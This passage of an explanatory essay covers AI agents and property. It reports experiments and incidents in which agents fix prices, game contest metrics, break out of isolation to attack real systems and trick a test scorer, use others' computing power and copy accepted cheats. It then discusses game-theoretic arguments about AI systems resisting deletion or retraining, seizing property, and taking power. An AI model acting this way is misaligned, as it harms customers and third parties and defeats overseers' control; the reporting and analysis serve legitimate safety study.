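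Newer models more often ended these conflicts in a truce. Most runs with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either ended with one agent locking the others out or never reached a settlement. With Mythos 5, a newer and more capable model, 98 percent of 120 runs ended in a truce. But the most capable models often used force first, locking the others out before negotiating.

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to a contest that the fastest program would win. In one case, the eventual winner had looked for measures of speed that would seem neutral but favor its own language. The losers then gave up on what their users had asked for. The agreement ended a wasteful fight but harmed those users, who were not party to it.

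Anthropic also tested undercutting, using three to eight agents that sold the same good and paid the same wholesale price. When the agents could talk privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they could not talk directly, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching public listings. Customers can lose the benefit of competition between AI sellers even if nobody can take anything by force. Copies of one model tend to make the same choices, though, and sellers with different models and histories may find it harder to collude.

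### Intrusions into real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The evaluation organization METR, which sent investigators to OpenAI for six days, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They obtained private records, shared them with one another, and used computing capacity that a customer of another company had rented.

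Many of these agents had been given impossible tasks. Judging by their written reasoning, most joined the attack to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, lists other motives, such as finding solutions to particular tasks and getting computing resources for the group. Agents recognized that the attack was outside their assignment, but went ahead partly to help their "peers". Before the main attack, some had asked for access to private datasets and, in a few cases, received it.

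The agents mostly cooperated, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that there is no evidence so far that any agent tried to report or stop the attack. That weakens the hope that AI systems will police one another. But most of the activity came from a single internal OpenAI model, and Brin's argument for mutual checks depends on different types of AI. OpenAI also set the limits of METR's investigation and could remove confidential information from the report. METR's investigators write that they disclosed any redactions that mattered to their conclusions.

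Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models entered the real systems of three other organizations during cybersecurity tests. In September, Anthropic added a fourth case that its first search had missed. A wider search of 481 million records of model activity found no further cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

Anthropic had deliberately switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and the models had internet access by mistake. Their instructions described the tests as simulations. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the tests were not simulations and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt by the models to hide what they did.

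In a separate test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the model's internet access was intentional in this case. The institute later replayed the situation for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often.

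Newer models attacked less often. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that the model from the incident began the attack in 83 percent of replays, while newer Claude models did so in 0 to 13 percent. The newer models also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement might not carry over to situations they believe are real.

These agents were working on tests that people had given them, not competing with a rival power for resources, and they had no income or territory to protect. They also could not choose between buying and taking, because they had no money. The incidents do show that agents will sometimes take other people's data and computing power when it seems useful for a task, even when they have no stake in owning either.

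### How one accepted cheat leads to others

One successful grab may make the next one easier, as Hanson fears. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) finds that rule-breaking spreads among AI agents in a similar way. In its 17 experiments, 20,111 agents worked on programming problems with a faulty test. Correct code failed the test, and an agent could pass it only by cheating in a way its instructions forbade.

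Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. When a shared record showed that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result, 94 percent cheated. When the record showed only honest work, 4 percent did.

In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents that then saw them cheated too. Vaid suggests two reasons why agents copy cheats. An accepted cheat seems to give permission, and any cheat, even a rejected one, shows agents a method that works. Rejecting a cheat removes only the first reason. Publicly punishing a theft could have the same drawback if it shows others how to steal.

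Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbors. With one planted cheater and no labels on anyone's work, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12 percent.

Warnings worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. In smaller teams, 20 percent of warned agents cheated when the cheat they saw had no label, but 82 percent did when the record marked it as accepted. In another experiment without such labels, the number of cheats among 80 agents fell from 61 with no warning to 12 with one warning and 2 with two warnings.

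Agents that had seen a cheat accepted were much more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation, but the difference mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem.

Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking may depend on the task. Nobody lost any property in these experiments, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. The experiments are evidence about how agents stop following a rule, and theft might spread less easily than cheating because its victims can resist.

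### Copying a rival's model

A dispute between American and Chinese companies over distillation comes closer to one real rival taking from another. Distillation means training one model on a stronger model's answers. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reports in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026).

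In talks that July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have caught up as much as they have, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models to build competing ones.

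A company that breaks those terms is closer to someone who breaches a contract than to a robber. The owner still has its model and can sell it, whereas the Bandanese lost their trees. But the owner loses part of its lead, and with it some of its power to charge high prices. Customers may gain at first, because a cheap copy undercuts the original, but developers who expect to be copied have less reason to pay for the next model.

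The owner can still refuse to serve a copier, which then loses access to later models. This resembles the boycotts that deter theft in repeated trade, but it works only if the owner can tell which customers are copying. The two sides also have no common enforcer, because they answer to different governments, as the Dutch and English companies did. Each government has an interest in its own companies' success.

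### Who enforces the rules now

Hugging Face did its own enforcement when it ended the July attack on its systems by cutting off the remaining agents' access. Since then, governments have focused on the companies that run the agents. California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, arguing that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

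The European Union has had stronger powers since August 2026. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026), the European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research, including tests like these, so the Commission may not be able to use its powers in such cases.

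Penalties for companies have an advantage over the punishments in the simulated towns, because a company has money to lose even if its agents ignore sanctions. But these penalties can work only while the company can control its agents and a government can make the company pay. The agents themselves own nothing that a court could take, though giving AI systems property rights might change that.

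## The proposal to give AI systems property rights

If an AI agent owned money, a court could fine it. The agent could also lose its savings if the legal system collapsed. Several writers argue that AI systems with something to lose would be safer to live alongside, and propose letting them own property and make contracts. They disagree about why this would protect people's property. Some expect AI systems to leave it alone because they would want to keep trading with people. Others think seizing it would put the AI systems' own property at risk.

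Robin Hanson, who also makes the market analogy, gave an early version of the proposal in a 2009 essay, *Prefer Law to Values*. He compared a future full of highly capable robots to a foreign country where someone plans to retire. A retiree has few skills to sell there, so she mostly needs the locals to obey the law and respect her savings. Hanson thought people could prosper among such robots if the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same law they used with people.

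### The game without rights

Salib and Goldstein (2026), a law professor and a philosopher, give the most detailed version of the proposal in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They start from present law, under which an AI system belongs to its maker, who can delete or retrain it at will. A company has reason to do this even to a fairly useful system. If the system's goals overlap with the company's by 40 percent, it is worth much less to the company than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 percent. A capable system would foresee this and might act before the company does.

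The proposal models the conflict between humans and AIs as a two-player game. Each player can attack, which means trying to disable the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals.

| | AIs attack | AIs ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans ignore | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Attacking yields 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if it does nothing. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers are illustrative, and Salib and Goldstein accept that different assumptions about the payoffs could produce a different game.

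Threats of punishment do little in this model, because the AIs already expect people to shut them down. A right not to be deleted might help, but only for some payoffs. Suppose people put the AIs to work and the law requires people to leave the AIs a share. The AIs will obey if their share is worth more than the 1,000 they would get by fighting. People will accept the arrangement if they keep more than the 3,000 they would get by ignoring the AIs. With 5,000 to divide, both sides would accept a split of 3,500 for people and 1,500 for the AIs. If a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead, no split would be acceptable to both.

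### What contracts change

Salib and Goldstein therefore look for rights that create new value to share. Without a court, a sale is a prisoner's dilemma. Buyer and seller get 3 each if both keep their word, but if only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both expect cheating, they don't trade and get 1 each. A court that makes the cheat pay compensation reduces the cheat's payoff to 2, so both keep their word. An AI could then sell people a vaccine design in return for computing time. Under present law, its owner could forbid the sale or keep the proceeds.

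Contract rights would be worth little without property rights, since anyone could take what an AI had earned. AIs would also need the right to sue for deliberate or reckless damage (a tort claim). Otherwise a customer could offer a low price and threaten to destroy the AI if it refused.

A contract between people and AIs not to attack each other would be unenforceable, because the winner of a war would also have defeated the court. The proposal relies instead on a long series of sales, each small enough for a court to enforce. In the combined game, the players can keep trading and earn 3 each per round, or either can attack and end the game. According to the model, seizing everything stops being more profitable after 1,667 rounds, when each player has earned 5,001 from trade, slightly more than the 5,000 from a successful surprise attack.

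The calculation does not discount later gains. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting would generally just mean more rounds, but this is true only for very patient players. With a discount factor of $\delta$ per round, endless trade is worth $3/(1-\delta)$, which is more than 5,000 only if $\delta$ is above 0.9994. At 0.999, it is worth only 3,000. The condition is easy to meet if a round takes a day, since players can then value next year's gains about 20 percent less than today's, but hardly anyone is patient enough if a round takes a year.

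The model also assumes that an attacker forfeits what it has already earned, so a player that attacks ends up with 5,000 in total, however long it has been trading. A real attacker would probably keep its earlier profits and add whatever it seized. The article's appendix has a shorter game in which three rounds of trade bring 12 in total and a surprise attack brings 10. An attacker that kept the 8 it had earned in the first two rounds would get 18 by attacking in the third. If attackers also keep their profits in the longer game, trade deters an attack only when the trade still to come is worth more than 5,000, even after 1,667 rounds.

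Even then, each side has to trust the other. If trade is worth 5,001, a player should attack if it sees more than about a 0.1 percent chance that the other will. After 2,000 rounds, trade is worth 6,000, and a player should trade as long as the other is less likely than not to attack. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting rights while AIs are still weak enough to control. People would then be giving up something valuable, which would make their peaceful intentions easier to believe.

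Some evidence suggests that trade promotes peace among people. The article cites research finding less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But in the Indian cities each side had something the other wanted to buy, and people might not always have anything that AIs want.

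### When people have little to sell

Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails if human work becomes worthless to AIs. People could still sell land and other resources, but only until the AIs had bought all they wanted. Salib and Goldstein think human labor could remain valuable for a long time because of comparative advantage. Someone has a comparative advantage at a task if she gives up less than others would by doing it.

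Their example is Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty takes an hour and charges $300. Alice is faster, but the half hour would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she hires Betty. Similarly, an AI with too few chips might pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use the chips for more valuable work.

The proposal fails if the AI is short of something people need to live. An AI short of energy would do better to seize the power supply and, in the article's words, "let humans starve in the dark". Salib and Goldstein hope that more capable AIs would end such shortages, perhaps by developing fusion power.

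They also argue that the more capable an AI is, the more it generally gains by handing over minor jobs. But comparative advantage sets no lower limit on wages. If Alice learned to do her tax return in five minutes, she would pay Betty no more than about $83. As AIs improve, they will pay people more only if they get better at their main work faster than at the jobs they might hand over.

Because war destroys resources, people have some protection even without trade. In another of the article's examples, a war destroys 20 percent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side expects to get 40 percent by fighting, so both would prefer a peaceful split that gives them more. However, the splits each side would accept depend on its chance of winning. If the AIs had a 95 percent chance, they would expect 76 percent from a war and people would expect 4 percent.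 A peaceful settlement could then leave people with anything between 4 and 24 percent, however much they had owned before.

People could improve their position by making AIs lose more from a takeover. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs seized power. They would also bar AIs from using their new wealth to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve themselves without human oversight. An AI that broke these rules could lose money or the right to make certain contracts.

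This argument leaves out rivalry between AI systems because its model treats all AIs as one player. Salib and Goldstein think this may be realistic if copies of the first such system share the same goals and act together.

### The fear of being next

Rivalry has a much larger role in *The case for AI property rights*, an essay by Assadi last edited in January 2026. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI labs. He accepts that people may one day do no useful work and live off their land and investments. He argues that AIs would still leave people's property alone, because a seizure would make every AI wonder whether it might be next. Even an AI that felt safe, he says, would suffer if others stopped working and investing.

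His main example is Alaska, where property not owned by the federal government is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the law, take it all and easily win any war that followed. He thinks the biggest reason they don't is that nobody would trust American property rights afterward.

It is less obvious why AIs that still work should identify with people who don't. Filan presses Assadi on this in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a podcast interview from February 2026. Assadi answers that most AIs can expect newer models to replace them eventually. If today's weaker AIs help to rob people for being useless, they set a precedent that others can later use against them.

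Some AIs might be confident that nothing will ever replace them. Filan imagines that these make up 60 percent of the workforce and weaker AIs the other 40 percent. Assadi thinks the weaker AIs might respond to a seizure with a sort of general strike, refusing to work for their old wages, and that the stronger AIs could then lose more than they had gained.

Filan replies that the strong AIs could kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the freed computers, an option human conquerors have never had. Assadi suggests that the weaker AIs could destroy the computers first. He also thinks an advanced economy might always need small, cheap models for simple jobs, in which case the strong AIs would have to replace any they killed.

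A rough calculation shows how much fear the argument needs. Suppose people own a share $h$ of all wealth, and a number of equally rich AIs own the rest. If the AIs seized everything and divided it equally, their combined wealth would rise from $1-h$ to 1. But suppose each then expected to lose a fraction $x$ of its holdings, either to later seizures or because the economy had shrunk. The seizure pays if

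$$1-x > 1-h, \qquad \text{that is, if } x < h$$

An expected loss of 3 percent is enough to protect people if they own 2 percent of all wealth, but if they own 60 percent, the expected loss has to be more than 60 percent, however many AIs there are. The fear of being next therefore protects people best when they own little. Since they would start out owning nearly everything, they would at first have to rely on the value of their work and their ability to fight back.

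Having many AIs also makes it more likely that one will start stealing. Filan asks what would happen if each AI had a 0.5 percent chance of seizing something and the first seizure made others more likely. With 100 such AIs acting independently, the chance of at least one seizure is 39 percent. In Vaid's experiments, most agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, which suggests that one theft could lead to many. Assadi finds the possibility somewhat concerning, but thinks AIs might police one another to protect the system.

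Assadi also argues that property rights would give companies more reason to build AIs that share their goals, a benefit that does not depend on fear. If AIs could demand wages, companies would recover their training costs only from AIs that chose to pay them back. Filan points out that a company able to build such AIs could probably make its AIs well behaved in general, in which case property rights would add little. Assadi expects the first AIs to be fairly easy to align, but thinks property rights would matter more later, as the values of new generations of AIs drifted away from human ones.

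### Other ways for AIs to organize property

Assadi accepts that his argument fails if AIs can gain by switching to a different system of property, and he considers three.

A single AI might own everything. It would have no other AIs to reassure, so it could take what it liked. This could happen if AI improved its own software so fast that one system far surpassed the others. Assadi's estimate depends on how many times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. Progress speeds up if that number is more than one.

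He thinks there is about an even chance that it has recently been more than one. But AI companies were also adding chips and data during that time, and they could not add them fast enough during such an explosion, so he puts the probability of an explosion at only 5 to 10 percent. On If Anyone Builds It, their book's website, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say that whether one AI will dominate is a hard question. They add that several AIs might choose to build a single successor that represents all their goals.

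AIs might also limit property rights to parties that are exceptionally good at making and keeping agreements. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs could inspect each other's minds and redesign themselves to be easier to check. Two AIs could also supervise the construction of a third that both trusted. People could not join such a deal because they could not tell a trustworthy design from one made to cheat them.

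Assadi doubts that these methods would work so well. Even perfectly rational parties can fail to reach a deal when they have hidden information, since revealing their true abilities might give up an advantage. They may also be unable to bind their future selves to a deal. He argues that neural networks are hard to understand even from the inside, and that one party could hide a back door in a jointly built enforcer. Less skilled AIs might be no better than people at finding it.

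He adds that differences in skill do not usually lead to theft. Amazon understands contracts and logistics far better than someone selling ice cream on a beach, but it doesn't rob the seller. This may be due more to the police than to precedent, though. The same courts have power over both of them, and Amazon would gain almost nothing from the ice cream.

### Where AIs might draw the line

The remaining possibility is that AIs respect one another's property but not that of humans, simply because they are human. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this, and illustrate it by comparing AIs to a farmer who takes his hen's eggs. They also imagine a city whose laws let mice own most of the property and make all the big decisions. It is easy to predict that the human residents will take over, though nobody can predict the day.

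In the calculation above, they think $x$ would be close to zero, because robbing people would be no evidence of how an AI treats other AIs. Assadi thinks $x$ would be much higher. The answer depends on why the other AIs believe people were robbed. They have nothing to fear if it was for being human, but an aging AI has good reason to worry if it was for being weak or idle.

Assadi sees no special reason for coalitions to divide along the line between AIs and humans. Future coalitions could include both, or one group of AIs could oppose another. But he thinks denying AIs all rights would make that line more obvious. Slave revolts have often led to indiscriminate killing of free people, as in Haiti in 1804, when the country's ruler ordered all the French there killed.

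His doubts about mind reading also bear on this question. If AIs can't verify each other's intentions, they have to judge by past behavior, and a record of theft should count against the thief. But neighbors also judge the farmer by past behavior, and they don't hold taking the eggs against him. Excluding a group doesn't require advanced technology, since the Dutch and English companies excluded the Bandanese by treaty in 1619.

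Filan suggests that if fear of setting a precedent protected the weak, people might have stopped killing pigs in the hope that AIs would one day spare people. Assadi replies that pigs do not respect anyone else's life or property in return. He adds that until recently hardly anyone had thought about future AIs, whereas AIs will know from the start that more advanced ones are coming.

People can keep promises, so they are better placed than pigs to be covered by property rules. But a much stronger AI would gain little from people's promise not to rob it, because it could prevent the robbery anyway. The rules would cover people only if some AI whose cooperation the others need saw an attack on people as a threat to itself. Weaker AIs could fill that role if they had savings and expected to become obsolete, but their fear would protect people only while stronger AIs still wanted their work.

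Mixed ownership might help more. If AIs held shares in the same companies as people, or lent them money, a thief could not take people's property without harming other AIs. Salib and Goldstein quote an account of something similar in early modern Portugal, where the Inquisition confiscated the property of wealthy merchants of Jewish descent. Other merchants could not collect debts from someone in the Inquisition's prison, so foreigners became reluctant to do business with any Portuguese merchant.

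In Portugal, the harm spread well beyond the victims, as Assadi's argument predicts. But the harm did not stop the seizures, because the Inquisition kept the property while others lost trade, and the king and the nobles could do little to restrain the Inquisition. The calculation above assumes that all AIs share the loot and the damage equally. If a few AIs could keep the loot while the rest suffered most of the damage, fear of precedent would have to be much stronger to deter those few.

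### What the historical cases support

Assadi uses War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918 to 1921, to show what happens when property rights disappear. The government nationalized industry without compensation, took peasants' crops and banned private trade. In the interview he says that industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent. War caused part of that collapse, but taking peasants' crops also gave them less reason to grow more. Robbing owners who do no work would have the same effect only if those who do work expected to be robbed next, and whether they would is disputed.

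Assadi also argues that conquerors rarely take everything. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule, and the Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility. When the Mongols planned to turn conquered parts of China into pasture, their adviser Yelü Chucai persuaded them to let the people keep farming and to tax them instead. In these cases, the conquered people were still useful, because local nobles made a country easier to govern and farmers paid taxes. These cases support Salib and Goldstein's argument, and Olson's account of the settled bandit, more than they support the idea that conquerors feared setting a precedent.

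The Cherokees, a closer test case, had treaties with the United States and had adopted modern farming and a system of government similar to the American one. Andrew Jackson's administration took their land anyway and sent them to Oklahoma. Assadi considers this irrational, because it gave other tribes less reason to trust American offers and made later wars more costly. Even so, breaking promises to the Cherokees did not end property rights among white Americans, who went on trading and investing with one another.

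Thomas Jefferson's earlier policy was to push tribes to adopt modern farming, so that they would need less land and the government could take most of the rest. Assadi describes this to Filan as a semi-coerced sale, and thinks it was economically rational though not necessarily just. Even in his view, then, a stronger group can gain by taking a large part of what a weaker group owns. He does not rule out future wars in which people lose some of their property.

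Assadi finds only one plausible case in which taking everything was clearly rational, the British colonization of Tasmania in the nineteenth century. The Tasmanians had been isolated for about 10,000 years, had very little technology, and had no central authority for the settlers to negotiate with. He expects humans to do better than the Tasmanians because AIs will develop gradually inside the human legal system instead of arriving from outside it. That could make it harder to exclude humans, but the Cherokees lost their land despite their treaties and reforms.

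### Owners without political power

Owners who have no say over the laws can lose their property without violence, because a government can tax them heavily or change the rules about what they may own. Alaskans have senators and votes as well as property, so their safety does not show what would happen to owners who had only property.

Salib and Goldstein face the reverse of this problem. The AIs in their proposal could own property but not vote, so people might tax them until their rights meant very little. They reply that foreign companies and immigrants without citizenship are in a similar position, and few governments tax them that heavily. A government that did would lose the benefits of their business and work.

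That is a fair reason to think AIs could have secure property without votes as long as people wanted to trade with them. It is less reassuring for people if they no longer do useful work. A foreign company can invest elsewhere if taxes rise, but idle human owners would have nothing to withhold. Some of the Indian royal houses in Assadi's example lost their lands in 1948, soon after the British left.

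Workers support retired people through taxes, so retirees may seem like a better comparison, but retirees can vote, and most workers expect to retire one day. AIs might have a similar reason to protect idle owners if they expected to become obsolete. Assadi is wary of relying on this comparison because people have special norms about the old.

He tells Filan that the risk of extinction or something comparably bad might be 5 to 10 percent if AIs had property rights, and perhaps twice as high if they did not. Most of the risk that remains with property rights comes from a single AI, or a tightly coordinated group, that quickly outgrows the rest of the economy. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably put the risk much higher, since they expect even competing AIs to leave people out.
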